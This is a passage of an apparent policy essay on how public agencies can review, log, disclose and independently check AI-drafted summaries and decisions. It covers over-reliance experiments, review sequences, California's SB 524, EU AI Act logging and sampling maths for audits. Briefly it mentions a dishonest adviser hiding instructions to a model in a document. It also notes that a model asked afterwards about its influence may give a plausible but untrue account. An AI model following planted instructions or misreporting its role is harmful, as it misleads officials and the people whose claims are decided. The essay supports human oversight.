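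The links still helped a little. When answers had no explanation, links reduced participants' agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68%. When answers included an explanation, as draft reasons always do, agreement fell only from 83% to 77%. Links also slightly increased agreement with correct answers and added between 11 and 30 seconds per question. These links led to websites that tended to contain the right information, whereas the link from Ms Lind's summary to page 8 leads only to the employer's account.

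It might help to show officials the evidence within the draft, so they don't have to click through to the source. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reviews research in which people engaged more with evidence that was built into the answer, for instance in a drop-down box. An agency could print the supporting passage under each sentence of the draft, preferably with the line or two before and after it in the source.

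Confidence marks have less support. One of the immediate designs in the meal experiment showed people the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure, and it did no better than the plain explanation. Marks can also mislead. In the X-ray study, the screen displayed a red triangle if the AI's confidence was at least 60%. Radiologists in the AI-first group reported 48% of the findings that the AI rated at 60–65%, but only 20% of those it rated at 55–59%. A few points of confidence can hardly justify that jump, so the triangle itself probably had a large effect. The gap was smaller in the group that diagnosed first, where the figures were 40% and 25%.

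If an agency marks doubtful sentences in a summary, officials may assume the unmarked ones are reliable. Neither marks nor source links can show what the summary leaves out.

### Warnings, training and reasons

A general warning that AI makes mistakes gives the official nothing specific to look for. Training may help more, but Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical research in which prompts at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias did. The UK Home Office has relied mainly on training. Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that all staff had to complete an "AI for all" course in 2025 and that caseworkers had been trained on the policy search tool, but that the tool had no standard operating procedure. A written procedure would at least settle whether officials should read the policy notes before or after the tool's answer.

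Agencies could also require officials to give reasons whether they accept or reject the AI's output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists this among the techniques that have reduced over-reliance, but warns that too much disruption can harm performance. The evidence doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons in real casework. The requirement would probably work best as a question that officials can't answer without opening the file, such as "Which document most favours the claimant, and why doesn't it change the outcome?" In Ms Lind's case, answering honestly would lead the official to page 41 or the doctor's letter.

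Showing arguments for both outcomes made Recchia and colleagues' online participants more cautious but not significantly more accurate overall.

An agency can't rely on staff preferences to choose among these designs, because participants in the meal experiment gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Those designs also tended to be more helpful to people who enjoy demanding thinking than to people who don't, so officials could improve on average while some hardly benefit.

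### A time budget

The UK asylum pilot cut the time per transcript by 23 minutes, from about 72 to 49. If officials had to read the file before seeing the summary, some of that saving could be lost, depending on which steps the summary had shortened. If an official also needed 5 minutes to write a provisional view and 8 to compare it with the summary and look up any differences, those two steps would take 13 minutes.

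| Minutes per transcript | If the summary replaced a second reading | If it replaced part of the first reading |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 49 | 72 |
| Provisional view | 5 | 5 |
| Comparison with the summary | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 62 | 85 |
| Compared with 72 minutes | 10 saved | 13 lost |

In the first case, the agency keeps almost half of its gain. This slightly overstates the tool's benefit, because the official's own note would also help her remember the case. In the second case, a review that requires officials to read everything eliminates the saving.

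Checking the summary sentence by sentence also takes a lot of time. At a minute and a half per statement, checking 15 statements takes up the whole 23 minutes, before the official has looked for omissions.

Higher caseload targets can then take up whatever time remains. Suppose an official spends six hours a day on transcripts. She can finish five if each takes 72 minutes and seven if each takes 49, so her manager may well raise the target to seven.

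| Daily target | Minutes available per transcript | Minutes left after 49 minutes of reading |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72 | 23 |
| 6 | 60 | 11 |
| 7 | 51 | 2 |

By setting a target of seven transcripts a day, the agency has in effect abolished the check, whatever its guidance requires. If the full sequence takes 62 minutes, the official can do about 29 transcripts in a five-day week, compared with 25 before. That is a real improvement, but well short of the 35 that the pilot's figure seems to imply.

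Time pressure may also make the output more influential. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI. In each session, the experts worked under time pressure on half of the images. The AI improved their estimates overall, but wrong advice overturned correct judgements at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger and led the experts to give the AI's figure more weight.

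### Does human review work at all?

Some critics think agencies shouldn't rely on human review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, surveyed 41 policies that require such review. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require, and that the promise of review therefore legitimises faulty tools and lets agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm those tools cause. He wants agencies to provide evidence that their proposed oversight works, and to get democratic approval, before they adopt a tool.

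The meal experiment supports his first point, because when the AI's advice was wrong, people were worse off even with the better designs than with no AI. The Home Office illustrates his second point. Norris said the department's "human in the loop" principle means that decision-makers can't decide a claim using the tools alone. Parliament can't tell from this how many bad summaries they catch.

Review can work, but how well it works depends on its design and on what the reviewer knows. The American child welfare workers who received wrong risk scores often disregarded them, helped by information that the model lacked. In the meal experiment, a simple change to the screen raised the share of correct answers from 8% to 27% when the advice was wrong.

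Much of the dispute depends on what would have happened without the reviewer. Suppose a model drafts 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and officials catch 15. If the agency would have used the tool anyway, review has prevented 15 errors. If legislators allowed the tool only because they were promised review, the other 35 errors got through as a result of that promise. Even then, the agency may make fewer errors with the tool than without it, because officials working alone might have made 60.

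Green's demand for evidence beforehand seems right for decisions that can deprive people of their income or safety. Meeting it isn't very burdensome, since an agency can put drafts with known faults into a practice set, give the set to officials under normal time limits, and count how many of the faulty drafts they catch.

### Two review sequences

The long sequence below is for refusals, benefit cuts and any case in which the parties dispute a fact. The agency shouldn't rely on the AI summary to identify these cases, as the summary made Ms Lind's case look simple. It can instead check the proposed outcome and compare the claim form with the employer's reply.

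1. The official reads the file, using an index that gives only page numbers and document types.
2. She writes half a page with her provisional view, the facts behind it, their page numbers and anything still missing. The system saves this note before it shows her any output.
3. She opens the summary and looks for differences in both directions. For each one, she goes back to the page.
4. The model, which hasn't seen her note, gives the best case for each outcome and quotes the passages it relies on. She checks the points that are new to her.
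5. She grants, refuses or asks for more evidence. She then records what changed her mind or, if nothing did, which document counts most against her decision and why it isn't enough.
6. The model turns her notes into a letter, and she checks every fact, rule and inference in it against her notes, and against the file or the law where they don't settle the point.

In a routine case, for example, a shop assistant loses his job when the shop closes. His employer confirms this, and the model drafts a decision granting his claim.

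1. The official reads the draft first, with the supporting passage printed under each statement.
2. She opens the documents that could reverse the outcome, here the claim form, the employer's reply and the last payslip.
3. She chooses a reason from a short menu, whether she accepts the draft or rejects it.
4. If she finds an error or a conflict between documents, or now expects to refuse, the case moves to the long sequence, preferably with a colleague who hasn't seen the draft.

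The agency should also pick about one in twenty routine cases at random, before anyone opens the draft, and send them through the long sequence. If the officials reviewing them keep finding facts that the short sequence misses, the cases aren't as routine as the agency thought.

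## Keeping records and informing the person affected

If Ms Lind appeals, the tribunal can see from page 41 that the refusal letter is wrong, but not how the mistake got there. The official may have misread the email or never opened it, and either she or the model may have written the false sentence. A log of the official's review would settle most of this. Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* reports that a lawyer for Massachusetts police chiefs told forces using AI to expect to be asked who wrote the report, whether anyone reviewed it, and whether the force can prove how it was created. A benefits agency should expect the same questions.

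### A sample log entry

A stranger with only the log and the file should be able to reconstruct the decision. The entry for Ms Lind's refusal might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| File | Version 4, 64 pages, last document added 9 April, fingerprint 7c1e90 |
| Tool | Model name and version, summary prompt 12, drafting prompt 7 |
| Flag | "Stated last day 3 March; payslip covers period to 10 March." Official's finding: holiday pay, false alarm |
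| Summary as first shown | "Claimant resigned on 3 March, citing difficulty with night shifts. Employer states that day shifts were available." |
| Draft as first shown | "The claimant left her employment without good cause. Day shifts were available to her and she did not ask for them." |
| Opened, in order | 10:02 summary (45 seconds); 10:03 page 2 (20 seconds); 10:04 page 38 (2 minutes); 10:08 draft (3 minutes) |
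| Not opened | All other pages, including 39–47 |
| Edits | "employment" changed to "job" |
| Response and reason | Accepted; "draft agrees with file" |
| Signed text | "The claimant left her job without good cause. Day shifts were available to her and she did not ask for them." |
| Signed | 10:11, official 308 |

The fingerprint is a short code computed from the documents, and it changes if anyone adds or alters a page. Without it, nobody could tell whether the model had left out the email or had summarised the file before the email arrived.

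The agency has to save the output as well as the model and prompt versions. The same model may write a different summary next time, and the supplier may have withdrawn the model by the time of the appeal.

The tribunal would learn from this entry that the model wrote the false sentence, and that the official signed the draft nine minutes after she started, without opening the emails or the doctor's letter on screen. It would also learn that her stated reason for accepting the draft was untrue, since she had not compared it with most of the file.

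### Reading many logs together

One quick signature could have an innocent explanation, such as a phone call with a colleague about the case. But if an official signs 60 refusals in a month and opens only the claim form in 45 of them, a manager should ask why. Managers can also use the log to check whether officials follow the agreed order of review. If officials must write a provisional view before they see the summary, for example, managers can compare the times recorded for the two steps.

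Near-identical reasons are harder to interpret because similar cases should produce similar reasons. Fifty people who lost their jobs when the same shop closed should get almost the same letter. Looking for repeated statements about what someone did or failed to do is more useful. Suppose 120 refusals contain the sentence "she did not ask for other shifts", and the agency searches the files and finds a request in 18 of them. It has then found a fault in the tool that would look like an isolated mistake in any single case.

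Logs also record which drafts officials accepted. Once someone has independently identified the wrong drafts, the agency can check whether officials accepted them less often than correct ones.

This comparison is possible only if the agency keeps the drafts as the model wrote them. In *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record*, Hopkins points out that when a reviewer corrects a mistake without recording it, the file looks the same as if the tool had made none. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error and officials correct 90 of those drafts. An agency that checks only the signed letters will find serious errors in 1% of them and may conclude that it can safely cut review time, although the tool made serious errors in 10% of drafts. Hopkins, who has worked in UK policing and safeguarding, suggests recording substantive corrections as "AI near misses" and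 measuring how often staff have to restore context or rewrite a conclusion.

A log of which pages an official opened, and for how long, can't show whether she was paying attention. A page might stay open for six minutes while she is away from her desk, and another official might take in an email in ten seconds. The log also doesn't record anything an official read on paper or remembers from an interview she conducted herself.

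Very short recorded times are more informative than long ones. If a page has 300 words on average, the file contains about 19,000, which would take 77 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Although rotas and payslips are quicker to read, nobody reads the whole file carefully in nine minutes. But a record of 77 minutes wouldn't prove she had read it.

### Privacy, surveillance and box-ticking

Storing text costs little. If the summary, draft, signed letter and list of opened pages take up 20 kilobytes per case, 100,000 cases a year need about two gigabytes. Privacy is a bigger concern, because the log creates a second place from which Ms Lind's health information can leak. The agency can reduce this risk by having the log point to the stored file instead of copying it, by restricting access and by deleting the log entry along with the case file.

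The log also records an official's working day to the second. If her manager sets a minimum reading time, she can meet it by leaving pages open, and the data will then be useless for detecting unread files. It would be better to report reading times by team and to look at one person's entries only when someone challenges a decision or a check finds serious errors. Staff should know these rules in advance, because an official who fears that every correction will count as lost time has a reason not to make any.

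Editing requirements for police reports can become box-ticking. Draft One, made by the American company Axon, turns audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report. It can require officers to do a minimum amount of editing, and it can insert obvious errors for them to remove. WXYZ's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* describes a demonstration by police in Warren, Michigan, in which the draft cleared the main suspect because of an alibi "involving a time loop". Officers there have to write only 10% of the narrative. An officer could delete the time loop, add a few sentences and never compare the rest with the recording. The planted errors catch officers who don't read the draft at all, but a plausible false statement would better test whether they checked it.

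Mother Jones' *Government documents show police disabling AI oversight tools* (2025) reports that six of the seven police departments that answered the magazine's records requests had switched off the features that made officers review drafts. The seventh required officers to make a small number of changes but let them bypass the requirement. An agency should therefore also log changes to the tool's settings.

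### The police drafts that disappeared

The most developed dispute about keeping AI drafts concerns Draft One, Axon's tool for writing police reports. In July 2025 EFF, an American digital rights group, reported that the product saved neither its first draft nor later versions. Officers copied the text into their report, and the draft disappeared when they closed the window. An Axon product manager had told a panel, "we don't store the original draft and that's by design", because the company didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors. A colleague compared Draft One to a word processor, where nobody expects an officer to save every draft.

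EFF's answer to the comparison is convincing. The same person writes a typed draft and the report that follows it, whereas here Axon's software writes the first text and the officer writes the second. If the report wrongly states that a suspect made a threatening gesture, it matters whether the software or the officer introduced the error. Draft One did have audit logs, but the relevant entries showed only that an officer had requested a draft, signed an acknowledgement or changed the settings. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, had turned off the printed AI notice and couldn't list their AI-assisted reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a notice and found more than 3,000 such reports by searching for the words "draft one". Some of this may have changed, because Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) has a section on usage reports.

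According to AGORA's *California SB 524*, which became law in October 2025, police must keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as they keep the official report. They must also record who used the AI and which footage it drew on. The report must name the program and state that AI wrote all or part of it, and the officer must sign that the facts are correct. The draft doesn't count as the officer's statement, so a defence lawyer can't treat a model's mistake as something the officer claimed.

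The law is weaker than its early versions. One, reproduced by LegiPlex, would have required police to keep every draft. *SB 524* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also contains a proposal to log who changed a report, which isn't in the final text. A court can now find every difference between the first draft and the signed report, but it may not learn whether the officer or a supervisor made a change. If an officer generates three drafts and edits the third, the law only requires police to keep the first draft. A benefits agency should save each version that an official sees.

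The main police union group, PORAC, objected to the cost of keeping every draft and feared that mistakes in the paperwork would look like misconduct. It said in KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025) that the narrower law was an improvement. The fear of punishment for clerical mistakes is reasonable, but the objection to storage costs is weak for a few pages of text, particularly when the software can save them automatically.

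It was unclear at first whether Draft One could comply. The bill's sponsor, an association of public defenders, told legislators that police would only have to adjust the settings. But after the law passed, Fresno police said they were still working with Axon on storing the first draft, which suggests that EFF had been right to doubt it. Axon promised to comply. Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* describes a newer feature that compares drafts with finished reports to learn each department's preferred style, and states that the original drafts remain in their source systems. Axon therefore seems able to keep drafts now, though the document doesn't establish that every department does so by default. The feature also shows that software can compare thousands of drafts with signed texts, and an agency could use the same method to count corrected facts.

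### A notice without a record

PORAC also argued that a notice on every page would make reports look less reliable and give defence lawyers something to attack. Two recent rulings by Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner in Arizona, partly support this. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* reports that he released a drink-driving suspect in November 2026 because he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" an arrest report written with AI. A notice at the end of the report said all the facts came from the officer's account, but the court didn't have that account. In a second case, he found grounds for the lesser charges but gave the evidence limited weight because he didn't know how much the AI had contributed.

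Gilbert police, who made the second arrest, said they knew of no other commissioner in the county making such findings, so this isn't an established rule. But an officer who discloses AI use may now be worse off than one who doesn't. If the court had the draft and the officer's own notes, it could see what the AI had contributed, which would remove much of this disadvantage.

Better wording alone won't ensure that a disclosure is accurate. The county prosecutor's office proposed a statement that the officer had used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid" for tasks such as grammar and organisation. An officer who started from Draft One couldn't truthfully sign that, because the software had written the first account of the facts.

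### How long to keep the log

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk tools to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 will require suppliers and agencies to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the tool's purpose, and at least six months unless other law says otherwise. Like the other high-risk duties, these have been postponed to December 2027 for the tools discussed here. The Act specifies in detail the minimum that logs must contain only for certain biometric systems, so a benefits tool might comply without saving the draft as the official first saw it.

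Six months is also too short for many appeals. If Ms Lind's case reached a tribunal in the eighth month, an agency that kept its logs only for the minimum period could already have deleted the evidence. California's approach of keeping the draft as long as the official report makes more sense. For casework, the agency should keep the log at least until nobody can challenge the decision any longer.

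Public-records law gives people access only to material that still exists. The ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* explains that AI output and the prompts used for work fall under the UK's freedom of information law if the authority holds them. Inaccurate output isn't exempt. When a tool keeps past conversations, staff must search them in response to a relevant request, and they should move official material to a records system with set retention periods. But the law doesn't generally oblige an authority to create new records, so people can't use it to obtain drafts that a tool has discarded.

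For her own case, Ms Lind would use data protection law, which gives her access to her own information. Freedom of information requests are for material that anyone may see.

### Telling people and letting them correct the summary

As of October 2026, UK asylum applicants still weren't told when AI summarised their interviews, according to Open Rights Group. Alsherif and Deen add that applicants can neither see nor correct the summaries. The barristers who advised the group thought this secrecy was likely to be unlawful. Article 26 of the AI Act will require agencies in the EU to tell people when they use a listed high-risk tool to make, or help make, decisions about them.

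A useful notice would tell Ms Lind what the tool did, for instance "A language model summarised your file and drafted this letter before an official reviewed it." A notice that says only that the agency "may use AI" wouldn't help her decide what to check. Even a specific notice comes too late if it arrives with the refusal. Dr Adé learned from the refusal letter that an officer had supposedly verified the AI-generated content.

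Sending the summary before the decision, with a week for comments, would be better. Ms Lind knows that she asked for day shifts, so she could notice the omission from a two-sentence passage faster than an official could find the request in 64 pages. Her reply would also draw the official's attention to the email. The agency should invite her to add missing facts as well as correct wrong ones, because every sentence in her summary is true.

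This step delays the decision, and someone who urgently needs benefits may prefer a quick answer. Asylum applicants may need a translation, which can introduce new mistakes. People with lawyers will probably use the opportunity more than people without them, so the agency can't treat silence as agreement. Some will also use it to argue their case again. For these reasons, the step makes most sense for proposed refusals, where the person has the most to lose and a week's delay is easier to justify.

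European data protection law already lets people see their personal data, have inaccurate data corrected and have incomplete data completed. The right to have data completed could apply when a summary leaves out someone's request for day shifts. Open Rights Group argues that denying applicants the chance to correct summaries may breach the equivalent UK rules.

It is less clear how far these rights extend to draft reasons. In a 2014 case about Dutch residence permits (C-141/12), the EU Court of Justice held that facts about an applicant in an official's internal note were personal data, but that the note's legal analysis was not. In a later case about exam scripts, the court took a broader view and treated an examiner's comments as the candidate's personal data. A summary of Ms Lind's file is therefore very likely covered, but the agency could try to withhold the part of the draft that argues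 she lacked good cause.

### The right to an explanation

An Austrian woman was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because she failed an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled in C-203/22 that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough for her to understand which of her data had been used and how. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough. The judges suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result could help.

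That right comes from the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, so an agency will argue that it doesn't apply when an official has genuinely reviewed the case. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap. It covers significant adverse decisions based on output from a listed high-risk tool, even if a person signs them. The person affected can ask the agency for clear and meaningful explanations of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. Because the right depends on the high-risk classification, it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. It also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

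An agency that wanted to meet both standards could write to Ms Lind:

"A language model summarised your file and drafted our reasons. The official read both and changed one word. We refused your claim because your employer said that day shifts were available and we found that you had not asked for them. Our decision could have been different if we had found that you asked and were told there were none."

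The last sentence would prompt her to send the email. The agency could take the first two sentences from the log. If it instead asked the model afterwards how it had influenced the official, the answer would be plausible but might not be true.

According to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Explaining application refusals* (2025), the department now sends the deciding officer's notes with most refusals of temporary residence (since July 2025) and permanent residence (since May 2026). It excludes some categories, such as humanitarian applications, and may remove sensitive passages. Applicants who go to the Federal Court are told to state that they haven't received the reasons, even if they have the notes, so that the court can request the complete version and check what was removed.

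Giving applicants the officer's notes is an improvement on a standard refusal letter, because they can see a false fact in time to challenge it. But the notes show what the officer wrote, and may not show what AI presented to the officer first. Alota's *AI emergence exposes growing divide among immigration lawyers and regulators* reports that the immigration department confirmed using AI to generate summaries for officers. The department could disclose these summaries to applicants by attaching them to the notes.

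### Public registers and withheld documents

Journalists and legislators can't learn from individual notices which tools an agency uses. The UK has a public register for this, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Its early entries included a Food Standards Agency model that helps councils decide which food businesses to inspect first. Neither of the Home Office's asylum tools is on the register, although Alsherif and Deen link to pages about both on another government site, the AI Knowledge Hub. The Home Office might argue that the tools influence decisions too little to belong on the register, but its pilots were too small to provide the evidence it would need.

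The EU will have a similar gap. Public authorities will have to register their use of listed high-risk tools in an EU database, but entries on migration, asylum and border control will go into a non-public section. The public would therefore be able to look up a benefits tool but not one that summarised asylum interviews.

The Home Office has also refused to release the prompts for the asylum summaries, and Open Rights Group reports that the department has disclosed its data protection assessments only in redacted form. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, the department's answers about training and testing contradicted each other.

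Agencies have some good reasons for secrecy. Canada's immigration department told Alota's publication that it wouldn't describe the techniques behind AI-assisted fraud, because the details could help people evade detection. Disclosing a summarisation prompt could allow a milder form of the same abuse. If applicants knew that the model was instructed to pick out threats by state officials, some might stress such threats in their interviews, and a dishonest adviser might hide instructions to the model in a document.

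This argument doesn't justify withholding error rates or the results of tests for bias. Knowing that specialists failed 45 of 203 summaries wouldn't help anyone cheat the asylum system. Even the prompt need not be kept fully secret. In C-203/22, the court held that a company claiming trade secrets must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Home Office could likewise show the prompt and the unredacted assessments to the borders inspector.

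## Checking the work independently

An inspector can't tell from the prompt how many decisions are wrong, so someone has to go back to finished cases. Even a reviewer who had no part in the decision on Ms Lind's case may well miss the email on page 41, as the official did, if the review starts from the summary and the refusal letter.

A check is independent if the checker works from the file, hasn't seen the AI output and gains nothing by agreeing with the decision. A reviewer has a reason to agree if she has to explain only her disagreements, or if she will soon be working beside the people she reviews. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), a draft report for a US federal advisory body, lists the length of reviewers' assignments among the choices an agency has to make.

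Each method of checking has its own gap, so an agency will need several.

| Method | What it measures | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second decision made blind | Whether someone without the AI output reaches the same outcome | A full reading of each file | Mistakes that both officials make |
| Random dip sample | The share of cases with an error | Reading hundreds of files | Rare faults |
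| Planted errors | The share of wrong output that officials catch | Building realistic test files | Faults that nobody thought to plant |
| Cases worked without AI | Whether the tool improves decisions | The time the tool would have saved | Small effects, and unofficial use of AI |
| Appeals | Wrong refusals that people contest | Little | Wrong grants, and people who don't appeal |
| Outside inspection | Whether the agency's own account holds up | Staff time and delay | Whatever happens between inspections |
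| Second AI model | Conflicts between the output and the file | Little per case | Mistakes that both models make |

### A second decision made blind

In a blind second decision, another official gets the 64 pages without the summary, the flag, the draft or the first decision. She decides the case and notes the pages she relied on. If she reaches a different outcome, a third person compares the two sets of reasons without knowing which official used AI.

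Unaided officials sometimes disagree too, so the agency has to know how often. If two unaided officials disagree in 12% of cases, and an AI-assisted official and an unaided one disagree in 15%, only the extra 3 percentage points could be due to the tool.

Independent checking is expensive. In March 2026 the UN's refugee agency published an audit of UK asylum interviews that recommended having a second person review a larger share of cases. According to EIN, the Home Office accepted seven of the ten recommendations in full but this one only in part. Such a review also wouldn't be independent if the second person had seen the first one's work.

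### How many files to check

To estimate an error rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, an agency has to check about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

cases. For a rate near 10% and a margin of 3 points, this gives 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03², or 385 cases. Narrowing the margin to 1 point takes about 3,460. At 72 minutes per file, 385 files take 462 hours, or more than twelve weeks of one reviewer's time. The 385 cases also give only one overall rate. An agency that wants equally precise figures for refusals and for grants needs a sample of that size for each.

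Finding no errors in a sample of files only limits how high the true error rate could plausibly be. If that rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n files is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so a rate of up to about 3/n is still compatible with the result. The true rate could be as high as about 15% after 20 files with no errors, or about 1% after 300.

The formulas work only for random samples. A computer should draw the cases from all finished work, including cases where the official rejected the AI output, and managers shouldn't be able to replace any of them. As in the Home Office pilot, the true margin of error is wider if a few officials account for most of the sample.

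### What counts as an error

The agency also has to define an error before it starts checking. The Home Office, for example, grades a sample of asylum decisions from QS1 to QS5. The blog post *A quick one from me on the stats* explains that QS3 means a significant error, such as a serious omission, and QS4 means a "fail error", but that decisions with either grade still count as correct. Only QS5 counts as incorrect, and the department gave that grade to 6% of the decisions it sampled in each of the past two years.

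The UK borders inspector used a different measure in *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026). His inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions in the year to October 2025 reached QS1 or QS2, against a target of 75%. The Home Office's own figure was 62%, and the inspectors couldn't reconcile the two. Depending on the definition, the department could report that 94% of its decisions were correct or that nearly half fell short of its own standard.

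The Home Office also has senior caseworkers check the specialists who do the grading. Some offices did not carry out these checks, and in those that did, only 38% of the assessments of decisions were satisfactory. Another team in the department rated the offices' own quality control "limited" and later raised this to "moderate", without taking the poor quality scores into account.

Random selection alone doesn't make internal review effective, as a programme at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals shows. The board decides disputes over veterans' benefits. For nearly 15 years, it randomly selected 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions for review by full-time staff attorneys. If they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before issuing it. *Quality review of mass adjudication* used this random selection to study the programme's effects across nearly 600,000 cases.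 According to SIEPR, a policy institute at Stanford, the researchers drew a "sobering picture" of an agency's ability to develop such a programme internally, and thought the programme, as then structured, was unlikely to fix the board's long-standing problems.

The board nevertheless reported that 94% of its decisions in 2018 were accurate, after increasing its output by 62% in a year. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* rejects that figure. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, later found shortfalls in how the board calculated its accuracy rate. The reviewers looked only for certain types of error, which the board itself had defined. An agency that doesn't count omissions in AI summaries as errors would have the same problem.

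### Estimating the errors nobody found

Two independent reviewers can estimate how many errors they have both missed. Suppose they read the same 200 files. The first finds 18 serious errors and the second 15, with 9 in common, so together they have found 24. The second reviewer caught 9 of the first one's 18, or half. If she also caught half of all the errors, her 15 are half the total:

estimated total = (18 × 15) / 9 = 30

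That leaves about 6 errors that neither of them found. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small, and the true total could plausibly be between 24 and about 37.

Now suppose that there really are 30 errors, but both reviewers start from the AI summary, which leads them past 12 of them. Among the other 18, the first reviewer finds 15 and the second 12, with 10 in common. The formula gives

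(15 × 12) / 10 = 18

The reviewers found 17 errors and missed 13, but they conclude that they missed only one. Because they both overlooked the same errors, their lists overlap too much, which makes each reviewer seem more thorough than she was.

Reviewers who haven't seen the summary can also miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for anyone to find, so the estimate is usually too low. It can be too high if the reviewers describe the same error differently and it is counted twice, so someone has to match their lists carefully.

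### Planting errors

An agency can plant mistakes in a tool's output to test how many an official catches. A random sample of a good tool's output contains too few mistakes to measure this. Airports test baggage screeners in the same way, using a system that adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the X-rays of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was planted. If it was, she examines the bag again with the planted image removed.

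*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed four years of results from a European airport, covering 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners, along with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did better on the planted images also did better in the covert tests, but they caught 79% of the real items, a lower share than of the planted ones. Planted errors are therefore useful for comparing groups or following a trend, but the rate at which people catch them overstates how many real errors they catch.

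Buser and colleagues also worked out how many images a fair score requires. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication, as long as the average catch rate stayed below 90%. A reliability of 0.8, the recommended minimum if a poor score has consequences, required 214 images on average. By the last half-year, screeners caught so many of the images that their scores were hard to tell apart, and even a reliability of 0.7 required 189 images. The screeners may have become better at the job or learned to recognise the images.

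The airport planted a threat in about 3% of bags. At that rate, an official who decides 25 cases a week would see a planted error less than once a week and would need more than two and a half years to reach 100. An agency should therefore use planted errors to assess whole offices rather than individual officials. If officials in an office catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the office's true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%.

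The test files should contain the kinds of error that blind reviewers have found in real cases, such as a missing doctor's letter or an invented rule. Copies of closed cases with changed names would work well, as long as the system stops any letter from going out. The agency should replace the test files often. It should also mix in correct drafts, because an official who rejects everything would catch every planted error. The airport study had no usable figures on false alarms, so its results couldn't show which screeners were suspicious of every bag.

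### Keeping some cases free of AI

None of these checks shows whether decisions would have been better without the tool. The Colorado trial is a good example of how to find out, and of how easily an agency could reach the wrong conclusion.

Magesh and colleagues had eight officials work on 200 old claims, using the AI tool in some weeks but not in others. Six quality reviewers then compared pairs of questionnaires without knowing the source of either. The reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts in 54% of comparisons with the questionnaires the agency had originally sent, and preferred the originals in 31%. An agency that compared its new work with its old work would therefore have judged the tool a success.

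But the reviewers also preferred the questionnaires that officials wrote without AI during the trial to the originals, by 56% to 26%. They had no clear preference between the questionnaires written with AI and those written without it. The officials in the trial may have been better than average, they had no backlog to clear, and they knew someone was studying their work. Any of these could explain the improvement over the originals. The researchers still expect the tool to help in a busier office with less experienced staff, which is plausible, but the trial didn't test it.

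After introducing an AI tool, an agency could randomly assign one case in ten to officials who work without it, and have reviewers check decisions from both groups without knowing which group each came from. If the agency decides 10,000 cases a year and the tool saves 23 minutes on each, the cases handled without it would take about 383 extra hours in total, less than a quarter of one official's working year. Checking the decisions would take more time than that. With 1,000 decisions from each group and an error rate near 10%, the comparison would reliably detect a difference of about 4 percentage points.

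The comparison fails if officials in the group without AI use it anyway. *Großbritannien*, an article in the partisan Austrian magazine ZurZeit, quotes Tuckett as writing that inspectors found signs of improper use of Copilot and ChatGPT in asylum decision letters and interviews. An agency that monitors only its approved tool would miss such use.

### What appeals miss

An agency can study appeals with little extra work, and a judge who has never seen the AI output is a good independent checker. But the cases that reach her are very unrepresentative of the agency's decisions. Suppose an agency refuses 4,000 claims, 400 of them wrongly, and grants 6,000, 300 of them wrongly. Of the 400 people wrongly refused, 80 appeal and 64 win. Of the 3,600 rightly refused, 180 appeal and all lose.

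Appeals have exposed 64 of the 700 errors, or about 9%, so the number of successful appeals greatly understates the number of errors. They have exposed none of the 300 wrong grants, because people rarely appeal against a decision to give them money. The success rate of appeals overstates the share of refusals that were wrong, since 25% of appeals succeeded but only 10% of refusals were wrong. *A quick one from me on the stats* calls the Home Office's 6% unrealistically generous in view of appeal results. That may well be right, but appeal results alone can't establish it, because people with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal.

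A tool that wrongly favours applicants could even make the figures look better, because fewer people would appeal. Tuckett describes an internal review in which a Home Office team sampled 47 of 348 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 lacked sufficient evidence and were therefore likely to be incorrect. These applicants may still be refugees, but the officials hadn't established that they were. None of them had any reason to appeal. Tuckett called the review limited, and the article in ZurZeit was wrong to apply its result to all of the roughly 34,500 grants.

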